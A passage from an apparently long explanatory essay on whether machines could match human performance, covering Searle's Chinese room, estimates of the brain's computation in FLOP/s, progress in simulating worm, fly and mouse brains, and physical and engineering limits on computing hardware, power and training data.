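If cracking a coconut on an engine block counts as a new discovery, even though the laws of physics allowed it before anyone thought of it, then the machine's discovery that it could ride a box should count as new too. Roli and his colleagues could object that the simulation's rules already allowed riding a box, but the same objection would apply to the human discovery.

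The third step is the weak point. A program doesn't need a list of possible uses in order to find one. People can describe new uses with an alphabet of only 26 letters, and a robot that controls its own joints can similarly combine small movements into actions its designers never considered. Finding a useful combination may take a lot of search or a good sense of what is worth trying, but this difficulty affects how well a program works and isn't a limit on all algorithms.

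A machine may well lack goals of its own, but that affects its reason for looking for a new use of an object more than its ability to find one. If someone tells a robot to open a coconut, the robot has a reason to examine an engine block as a possible tool.

### The Chinese room

Dreyfus, Fjelland, and Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman all argue that machines will do some things badly. People often cite John Searle's Chinese room argument, from his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, in the same debates, but it does not imply that machines will do anything badly.

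Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in his book, copies out the ones listed as the reply, and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what they mean. A computer also only handles symbols according to rules, so Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

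Many philosophers reply that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Whoever is right, Searle grants for the sake of argument that a program can match human performance, since he supposes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. His conclusion is about whether running the program is enough for understanding.

Searle rejected the suggestion, made by defenders of AI, that a program's symbols would gain meaning if a robot's camera and limbs connected them to the world. He replied that the camera would only pass more symbols into the Chinese room, and that some of the answers from the man inside would now move the limbs without his knowing it. Searle accepted that machines could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. But he thought that a thinking machine would need physical powers equivalent to the brain's, and that no program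 could supply them by itself.

In *From Maps to Metabolism* (November 2026), Bishop and Nasuto combine Searle's argument with earlier work on the body's role in cognition. They argue that a computation is a description people give of a physical process, much as a map describes a landscape, and that consciousness depends on the process itself. They think consciousness needs the kind of self-maintaining chemistry found in living things, but they leave open the possibility that people could build an artificial system with the right physical organisation.

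They also discuss Alexander Lerchner's argument that adding sensors and motors to a program can't make it conscious. A robot's sensors turn light or pressure into voltages and then into numbers, the program calculates with the numbers, and motors turn the results back into movement. Lerchner argues that the program deals only with numbers at every stage.

If Bishop and Nasuto are right, a robot cook might experience nothing, but it wouldn't necessarily cook badly. They name no task that such a robot must fail, and they take Searle to have shown that behaviour can look like genuine agency without any understanding. However, they mention theories, including Penrose's, in which consciousness changes what the brain does. If one of those theories were true, a machine without consciousness might also perform worse.

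## How much computation a brain does and how much has been simulated

Penrose believes no ordinary program could do everything a brain does, and Landgrebe and Smith believe nobody could get an adequate model of one. The most direct evidence on both claims comes from neuroscientists who have tried to model single neurons and then whole small brains. Their work also gives a rough idea of how powerful a computer would have to be to match a person.

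### Why a brain has no single FLOP/s rating

An engineer can calculate a chip's FLOP/s from the number and speed of its arithmetic circuits. A brain has no such circuits; its neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called *spikes*, through junctions called synapses. So we can only ask how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same tasks.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares its title question to asking how many bricks it would take to replace a steel bridge. Someone who studies the bridge carefully can find a number that would be enough, but a cleverer design might need fewer. It also makes little sense to call any number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel.

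The answer also depends on how much detail a model needs to match the brain's performance. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a model of the average activity of groups of neurons would need about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, while a model of the random behaviour of single molecules would need about 10<sup>43</sup>.

Estimates of how much computation a brain does can vary greatly depending on what is counted as an operation. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count each release or binding of a signalling molecule as one operation. They assume 10<sup>11</sup> neurons that each fire 10 times a second, with 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 molecules per synapse, which gives 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. If they count firings of neurons or synapses instead, they get between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>, and the information in the spikes alone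 amounts to a few trillion operations a second. None of these operations is a FLOP, so we can't use the figures to work out how large a computer would be needed.

### Four ways to estimate it

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- **Counting mechanisms.** Decide which processes in the brain matter for its performance, and add up the FLOP/s needed to model them.
- **Comparing with working programs.** Find a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scale up. Moravec estimated that the retina's job takes about 10<sup>9</sup> calculations a second, which gave him 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain.
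- **Energy.** The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy (the Landauer limit), so the brain can't erase more than roughly 10<sup>22</sup> bits a second.
- **Communication.** The group AI Impacts estimated how fast signals travel between neurons, and compared this with similar measurements on a few computers whose FLOP/s it knew. The result was 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

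Carlsmith relied mainly on the first method. The retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, and some newer models of retinal neurons need far more computation than Moravec estimated. He didn't consider the energy argument conclusive, and he hadn't checked the communication estimates.

He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is a less than 10 per cent chance that a machine needs more than 10<sup>21</sup>. For both estimates, he assumed that the computer has the right software and enough memory. He also assumed that a computer can do what a brain does, so his figures are not evidence that it can.

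### One estimate, step by step

When a spike arrives at a synapse, it pushes the voltage of the receiving neuron up or down by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. If nothing else about the spike matters, a computer can model this with a single addition. The total is then

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

Carlsmith gives a range for each input. The middle column below takes the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

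| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10<sup>14</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10<sup>13</sup> | about 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |

The number of operations per spike affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 100, while the other two inputs change it by a factor of 10 each. The high value for operations per spike allows for details such as how a synapse's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 operations.

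Several older estimates assumed around 100 spikes a second, which would multiply the result by 100 or more. The brain's energy supply makes such a high average unlikely. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would use more energy than the whole brain normally does if they averaged 1.8 spikes a second.

The formula also assumes that a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond, which is 1,000 updates a second rather than between 0.1 and 1. This increases the computation at least a thousandfold without adding any detail about the brain.

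Determining when each neuron fires also takes computation, and can take as much as all its synapses. A simple *integrate-and-fire* model adds up the inputs and fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. It takes about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model also tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. It takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the same number of neurons.

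### How complicated a single neuron is

A neuron may be more complicated than either of these models. It receives most of its input on branches called dendrites, which can produce their own spikes and combine inputs in ways other than simple addition.

David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021; Carlsmith describes the 2020 preprint) tested how large an artificial neural network would have to be to copy one neuron from the cortex. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of the neuron and trained networks to predict the model's behaviour millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the model's voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated a spike as more likely in the one with the spike about 99 per cent of the time.

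Running this network takes about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, so running 10<sup>11</sup> such networks would take 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure. Most of the difficulty of imitating the neuron came from one type of receptor. When the researchers removed its effects from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

This is a reason to take high estimates seriously, but it's weaker than it looks because the researchers fitted the network to another computer model and didn't show that it matches a living cell. They also said that a much smaller network might do as well. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system itself could perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't perform all the computations a supercomputer can.

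Tests on living tissue suggest that simple models can predict much of how neurons respond. One fairly small network predicted how cells in a salamander's retina respond to natural images, with a correlation above 0.7. The retina's own responses to repeated images had a reliability of about 0.8, so there wasn't much left to predict. For pyramidal neurons, the main type in the cortex, simple models have predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes. But in those experiments researchers injected current into the cell body, which bypasses whatever the dendrites do.

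A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produces a rhythm that controls the stomach muscles. Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm, which shows that exact copying isn't always necessary. But Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who has studied the circuit for decades, told Carlsmith that most models can't reproduce the circuit's smooth changes between modes of operation.

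### Recent estimates and an outlier

Later estimates haven't narrowed the range much. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses a central value of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s and reports a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> in the literature. Counting only spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and including computation in dendrites and slower chemical signals raises the estimate. Sharma summarizes earlier reviews and doesn't provide an independent measurement.

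In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) estimate a much higher figure, 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. They assume the brain works in "neural spheres", groups of neurons arranged to use as little energy as possible. In their simulations, some spheres repeat a pattern of spikes only after a very long time, and others fire almost at random. They propose that the first kind stores information and the second processes it.

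Nobody has shown that brains store and process information this way. The simulated spheres were small, often with only five or ten neurons. In the spheres that stayed active, neurons typically fired between 76 and 340 times a second, while neurons recorded in living animals usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Ma and Guo defend their figure by calculating that it would put the brain at up to 79 per cent of the efficiency that the Landauer limit allows, but every lower estimate is also within that limit. A 1998 study by Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use between 10<sup>5</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup> times the thermodynamic minimum, which is hard to reconcile with an efficiency so close to the limit.

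### Power and memory

If a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s on 20 watts, it performs between 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per joule. Sharma estimates that AI chips in 2026 achieve about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule in practice. At that rate, a machine would need 1 kilowatt to match the low estimate for the brain and 100 kilowatts to match the high one. On these figures, the brain is 50 to 5,000 times as energy-efficient, with most of the uncertainty coming from the estimate of how much computation it does.

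Simulating a brain takes memory as well as speed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a fairly simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One leading AI chip is fast enough, but even the one with the most memory holds only 288 gigabytes. If a human neuron took no more memory than a mouse neuron, 86 billion of them would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or 4,500 to 9,000 such chips. The chips would also have to exchange signals quickly enough to keep up with one another.

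### A human lifetime and a training run

At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a person's brain would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 30 years (about 9.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in June 2025 that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, roughly 20 times as much.

This calculation depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation the brain does. If the brain performs 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, it would perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in thirty years, five times as many as GPT-4's training used. So we don't know whether thirty years of brain activity or GPT-4's training takes more computation.

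The totals also measure different things. The 10<sup>24</sup> for a person includes thirty years of seeing, walking and talking as well as learning, but leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain. GPT-4's total covers only training, and the model needs more computation every time it answers a question.

The comparison also doesn't show that enough computing would produce a human-level machine. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, training GPT-4 took as much computation as a brain does in many human lifetimes, yet GPT-4 still couldn't learn a new job over several months as a person can. Even a great deal of computation doesn't help if the program is wrong. The comparison does suggest that AI companies may already have computing on the scale of a human life, so a shortage of computation isn't an obvious reason for a machine to fail.

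### What a simulated worm can do

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style well. If asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of her brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Either could match human performance at a task, but only an emulation tests whether the mechanisms neuroscientists know about are enough to explain what a brain does.

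The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has some 300 neurons. Biologists published its *connectome*, a map of its neurons and their connections, in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combined this map with models of the worm's cells and body to make a virtual worm that can crawl. However, researchers have measured only a few of the real worm's ion channels, so the project had to borrow many values from other animals. Signals also ran only from the nervous system to the body, so the virtual worm couldn't react to what it touched.

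BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, connects a worm's simulated neurons to a simulated body, whose movements change what the neurons sense. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail and a body with 96 muscles, and the virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. The modellers checked five of the simulated neurons against electrical recordings. They adjusted the strengths of the connections, rather than measuring them, until the neurons' activity rose and fell together roughly as it does in living worms. The model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and so far reproduces only this behaviour.

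Another approach is to train a neural network directly on recordings of neural activity, without modeling the biology. Simeon and colleagues pooled data from 284 worms and could predict the activity of a worm's neurons for about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Nearly forty years after biologists mapped the worm's wiring, nobody has a model that reproduces the worm's behaviour in general. This is a reason to doubt that a wiring diagram of a human brain would be enough to simulate it. The obstacle is missing data rather than computing power, since an ordinary computer can run the worm models. Even the best recordings capture only about half of the neurons at once. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often didn't travel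 as expected from the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift beyond their immediate neighbours, and existing models leave out many of these.

The known gaps in modelling the worm involve ordinary chemistry that people can measure, and the failures so far give no evidence of a process that a program couldn't follow. Landgrebe and Smith could still cite the worm as a small organism that nobody has modelled successfully, and until a model works, nobody can be certain that ordinary chemistry is all that's missing.

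### Flies, mice and human-sized models

The most impressive results so far come from fruit flies. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who later co-wrote the brain emulation report, and his colleagues turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain into a working model with more than 125,000 neurons. Each neuron was a simple integrate-and-fire unit with the same electrical properties. The researchers used predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and tuned one number, the overall strength of a synapse.

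When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that real flies use for feeding. The model also predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on living flies broadly confirmed these predictions. The model had so little to adjust that the researchers couldn't have tuned it to produce these results, so the wiring must carry much of the information. But the model had no activity unless someone stimulated it. It also left out hunger, learning and most chemical signals, and it didn't control a body.

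A second fly model from 2024, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, covered part of the visual system. They didn't know how strong the connections were, so they kept the real wiring and trained the network to detect movement. Many of the simulated neurons then responded like the real ones, although the training used no recordings of neurons.

The largest piece of mouse brain with a dense wiring map is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the tracing. Modellers therefore have to fill in most connections from statistics. The Allen Institute did this in a 2020 model of about 230,000 neurons in the same part of the cortex, then adjusted the connections to bring the model's firing rates close to recorded ones. After the adjustment, the model's neurons responded most strongly to particular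 directions of movement, as real ones do. The model reproduced some responses to images, but none of the behaviour a mouse bases on what it sees.

Simulations can also be very large without being accurate. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. He didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synapses, so the program regenerated them at every step. In 2025 researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute used the supercomputer Fugaku to run a model of the entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Both projects showed that computers can run models of this size, but neither model used the actual wiring of an animal's brain.

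Europe's large brain projects are a reason to be cautious about schedules. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with about €1 billion over a decade, had related goals. The online guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 says this work produced useful tools and data, but that several of the original goals were harder to reach than expected.

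### What is still unmeasured in a human brain

The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and researchers have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them. Images of a whole human brain at this level of detail would take up more than 2 billion terabytes.

Cost is an obstacle to mapping even a mouse brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to image one and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing of its neurons. Software has since removed much of the need for correction, and recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost nearly $9 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

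A complete map of the brain's wiring would leave out much of the information needed to model it. Electron microscopes show where synapses are, but reveal little about their receptors and ion channels, which affect how strongly and quickly they act. Nobody has measured how most of a person's synapses change as the person learns. The role of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, is also uncertain. Much of the variation in the FLOP/s estimates comes from uncertainty about which of these details matter.

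Recording a living brain may be harder still, because researchers can't spread the work over years as they can when imaging a dead one. They have to record the brain while it works, with equipment that mustn't damage it. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing each one. In mice, the most anyone has recorded is about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent. In people, researchers can record single neurons only during medical treatment and in tiny regions.

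Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend measuring everything in worms, flies and young zebrafish first, to find rules for predicting what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry. Those rules might then fill the gaps in a map of a human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is probably a few decades away. That forecast depends on methods for inferring function from structure, which don't yet work reliably even in the worm.

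## Limits on computers set by physics and by engineering

The obstacles to copying a brain are mostly missing measurements. But any machine that matched human performance, whether or not it copied a brain, would also need hardware fast enough to run its program. Physics sets some limits on hardware that no future technology can overcome. The chips, memory and power supplies that people can make today set much tighter limits, which change from year to year.

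### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum heat a computer must give off when it discards information. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 either way. The reset turns two possible states of the cell into one. But under the laws of mechanics, two different states of the world never become the same state, so the difference must remain somewhere outside the cell. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

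To put a number on this, physicists use entropy, which equals k ln W for a system that could be in any of W equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting the cell halves W and so lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. If they are at temperature T, that takes an amount of heat

E = kT ln 2

At body temperature (310 kelvin), the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. A brain or computer running on 20 watts at that temperature could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. Cooling a computer doesn't reduce the total energy used, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the computer saves.

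Converting 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bit erasures a second into FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each FLOP erases, which depends on the circuit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated this for very simple arithmetic on 4-bit numbers. A bare multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them, or 30, switch during each operation. The control circuits in a practical chip could raise the number of switches to 3,000. If each switch erased one bit at the Landauer limit, 20 watts would be enough for between 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Even the lower figure is about 2,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for matching the brain.

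### Computing without erasing

Only logical operations that lose information have to release heat, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). NOT loses no information, because anyone who sees the output can work out the input. AND loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. In the 1950s John von Neumann had wrongly guessed that every logical operation must release at least kT ln 2 of heat.

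A *reversible computer* uses only operations that can run backwards. One of them, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and because the gate keeps those two bits, no information is lost. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations are enough for any computation. Intermediate results fill up memory, but the machine can copy its answer to a blank part of the memory and then run the computation in reverse, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state without erasing any information.

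In principle, a computation can use as little energy as one likes, but pushing charge through a circuit quickly wastes energy in its resistance, so a reversible machine has to run slowly to save much. Correcting an error also means discarding information, which dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. Ho and colleagues left such circuits out of their estimates because using them would require substantially redesigning today's chips.

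### How fast matter can compute

Quantum mechanics limits speed as well. A system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least a time πħ/2E to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the first. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can do at most

2E / πħ

operations a second. Dividing the work among more circuits doesn't raise the total. With N circuits, each gets an Nth of the energy and runs N times slower.

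Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram computer that uses all the energy in its mass (E = mc², or about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules) and got 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Nobody will build this machine, because its memory would be a plasma at a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion, and just removing its errors would take about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, roughly the output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit further, by a factor of about a thousand if the machine works in parallel and a billion if it works one step at a time.

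Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons flipped it 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, the kilogram would do 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. But reading even 10<sup>23</sup> bits of the results one after another, at 10<sup>12</sup> bits a second, would take about 3,000 years.

 

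### Delay at the speed of light

No signal can travel faster than light, so communication between the parts of a large computer takes time. Ho and colleagues calculate that light covers only 16 centimetres in one tick of the 1.83 gigahertz clock in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Parts further apart than that can't exchange signals within a tick, so they have to work separately for a while and compare results later.

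Signal delay also affects brains, and much more severely. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and many in the brain are far slower. At that speed, a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, about the length of a brain. Light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of a small country could send a message from end to end as quickly as a brain can, if the speed of light were the only cause of delay.

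All these limits are far above human performance. A kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle do 10<sup>25</sup> times as many operations a second as Carlsmith's central estimate requires, and the Bekenstein bound on information leaves just as much room. The limits do rule out some ways of copying a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modelling the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s, a thousand times more than Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter. But matching what people do shouldn't require that much detail.

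### Energy per operation

Present chips are nowhere near the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues collected typical figures for the energy that different steps take:

| Step | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10<sup>-13</sup> |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 6 × 10<sup>-13</sup> |
| Reading one bit from the main memory | 5 × 10<sup>-12</sup> |

If a 16-bit operation erases around 500 bits, the arithmetic alone uses about 100,000 times the Landauer minimum.

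Much of the energy a chip uses goes into its wires. A modern chip contains kilometres of them, and each has to charge and discharge to carry a signal. The energy this takes depends on the wire's capacitance and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed in the past decade or two. Lowering the voltage would save a lot of energy, but transistors would then stop switching off properly. *The Race for Low-Power AI Hardware* (Heffernan, 2026) notes that, at room temperature, an ordinary transistor's control voltage has to change by at least 60 millivolts to reduce the leakage current tenfold. Engineers are working on transistors that use quantum tunnelling to get below this limit.

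Ho and colleagues estimate that current types of chip could reach at most about 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule, around 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. They aimed for accuracy only to within a factor of ten. The efficiency of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold improvement would take about 20 years. A chip at this limit could do 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, the high end of the usual estimates for the brain, on about 21 watts. This assumes that 4-bit arithmetic is precise enough, which some estimates of the brain's precision support.

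For now, energy per operation mainly affects cost. A less efficient chip can still do the same calculation with a bigger electricity bill.

### Moving data between memory and processor

A chip can't calculate with numbers until they reach it. Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes much longer than doing arithmetic with it and uses about 500 times as much energy.

A language model might have 100 billion adjustable numbers, each taking one byte. To produce one word, or part of a word, it has to use nearly all of them. A chip that reads 8 terabytes a second from memory, about the rate of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, needs 12.5 milliseconds to fetch them. The same chip could do the arithmetic, about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations, in about 40 microseconds. If the chip served one user at a time, its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

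Companies reduce the time chips waste waiting for memory by answering many users at once, so that each number fetched is used in more calculations. They can also divide the model between chips that fetch their shares simultaneously. Slow memory therefore limits how quickly and cheaply a model can answer one person, but not which answers it can work out.

Memory became much more expensive in 2026. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited in Kiến Thức's *Cơn khát AI khiến giá RAM tăng phi mã*, a Vietnamese news report. Manufacturers sold only about 4 per cent more memory in the third quarter than a year earlier, but their revenue rose nearly fivefold. Some large new factories won't contribute much until 2027 or 2028. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply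 problem* (Hively, 2026) links the shortage to soaring GPU prices.

### Chip size and heat

The machines that print chips can expose an area of only about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, and Nvidia's H100 nearly fills it. To make anything larger, manufacturers must join separate pieces of silicon in one package, as Nvidia does with Blackwell. According to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026), a shortage of packaging capacity is one reason AI chips are hard to get.

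Packing chips closely together shortens the wires but concentrates the heat. Centrum.cz's Czech news report *Nvidia Kyber navýší spotřebu racku na 75násobek aktuálního průměru* gives AI researcher Jessie Dong's figures for the power used by one rack, a cabinet of computers. An average rack in existing data centres uses about 8 kilowatts. Racks of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, need about 40 kilowatts, Blackwell racks about 120, and the coming Kyber racks 600. Hardly any existing building has the wiring and cooling for Kyber racks.

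Chips overheat if they run too fast. For this reason, clock rates have stayed at a few gigahertz for about twenty years, and most of the growth in computing in that time has come from doing more operations at once. This suits neural networks, because most of their calculations can easily be done in parallel, but it helps less with tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

### Power supply

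Heffernan reports International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. The 2025 figure is an average of 55 gigawatts, about as much power as 2.8 billion human brains use. It includes ordinary data centres as well as those for AI.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned chipmakers in November 2026 that companies can't deploy data centres at an ever-increasing rate. Local opposition can also delay construction. Kiến Thức cites a count of at least 45 projects, worth $68 billion, that stalled or fell behind schedule in the second quarter of 2026.

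Even so, we already have enough power for one very large machine. The biggest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s if every chip works at its peak. Carlsmith thought it less than 10 per cent likely that matching a brain takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Power supply therefore limits the number and cost of such machines more than it limits whether people could run one.

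### Training data

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is limited. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable public stock was about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and that AI developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. Developers can train on the same text several times, but the model learns less from each repetition.

Unlike expensive electricity, a lack of data could limit what a model can do, because more computation doesn't supply facts or skills missing from the data. But some kinds of data are easy to make. Dettmers (2026), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how his group trained a model to fix software. They picked functions from a working program, told another AI model that there was a bug nearby, and recorded its attempts to find and fix one. The attempts were useful training examples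 even though there often wasn't a bug. The group had a list of 51 types of bug to suggest, so a program with 1,000 functions could yield 51,000 examples.

Generating new training data works well for software because the computer that runs the model can also run the program it is changing. Recording a robot's attempts to fold clothes requires a physical robot and enough time for each attempt. Machines could also learn from less data. People become fluent after hearing and reading well under a billion words, while some recent models have trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. How much the supply of data limits AI therefore depends heavily on how the machine learns.

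### Delays in large clusters

Companies train large models on many thousands of chips. In each round of training, the chips process different parts of the data and then combine their results. The next round can't start until they finish, so one slow connection can delay the rest. Processing more data per round lets more chips work at once, but beyond a certain point it does little to improve the model.

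Breakdowns cause delays as well. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers save the model's state regularly so they can restart from a recent point.

Clusters have kept growing despite communication delays. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports Huang's statement that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Nvidia sells the chips, which is a reason to discount Huang's announcement that AGI has arrived, but OpenAI did release a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Two researchers connected with Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that moving data would start to make training inefficient at around 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP for a three-month run, about a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4. Past that size, companies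 could train for longer or find methods that need less communication. Delays mostly limit how large a model anyone can train in a reasonable time.

### Dettmers's argument

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that people who expect AGI treat computation as abstract and forget that it is physical. Useful computation has to bring together information from different places, and moving information gets harder with distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with memory. He says manufacturers could easily make a chip capable of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

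Dettmers also claims that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. For years GPUs improved exponentially too, so AI developers got steady progress at a manageable cost. He believes this ended when GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and that the gains since then came from features that manufacturers can add only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thinks there is "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

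His definition of AGI is also demanding, since it requires AI to do everything people can do, including physical work. He says robots could learn such work from examples, but that collecting examples from the physical world costs too much. He also thinks many of the remaining tasks aren't worth automating. For example, he would rather spend a few minutes folding his own laundry than have a robot do it badly.

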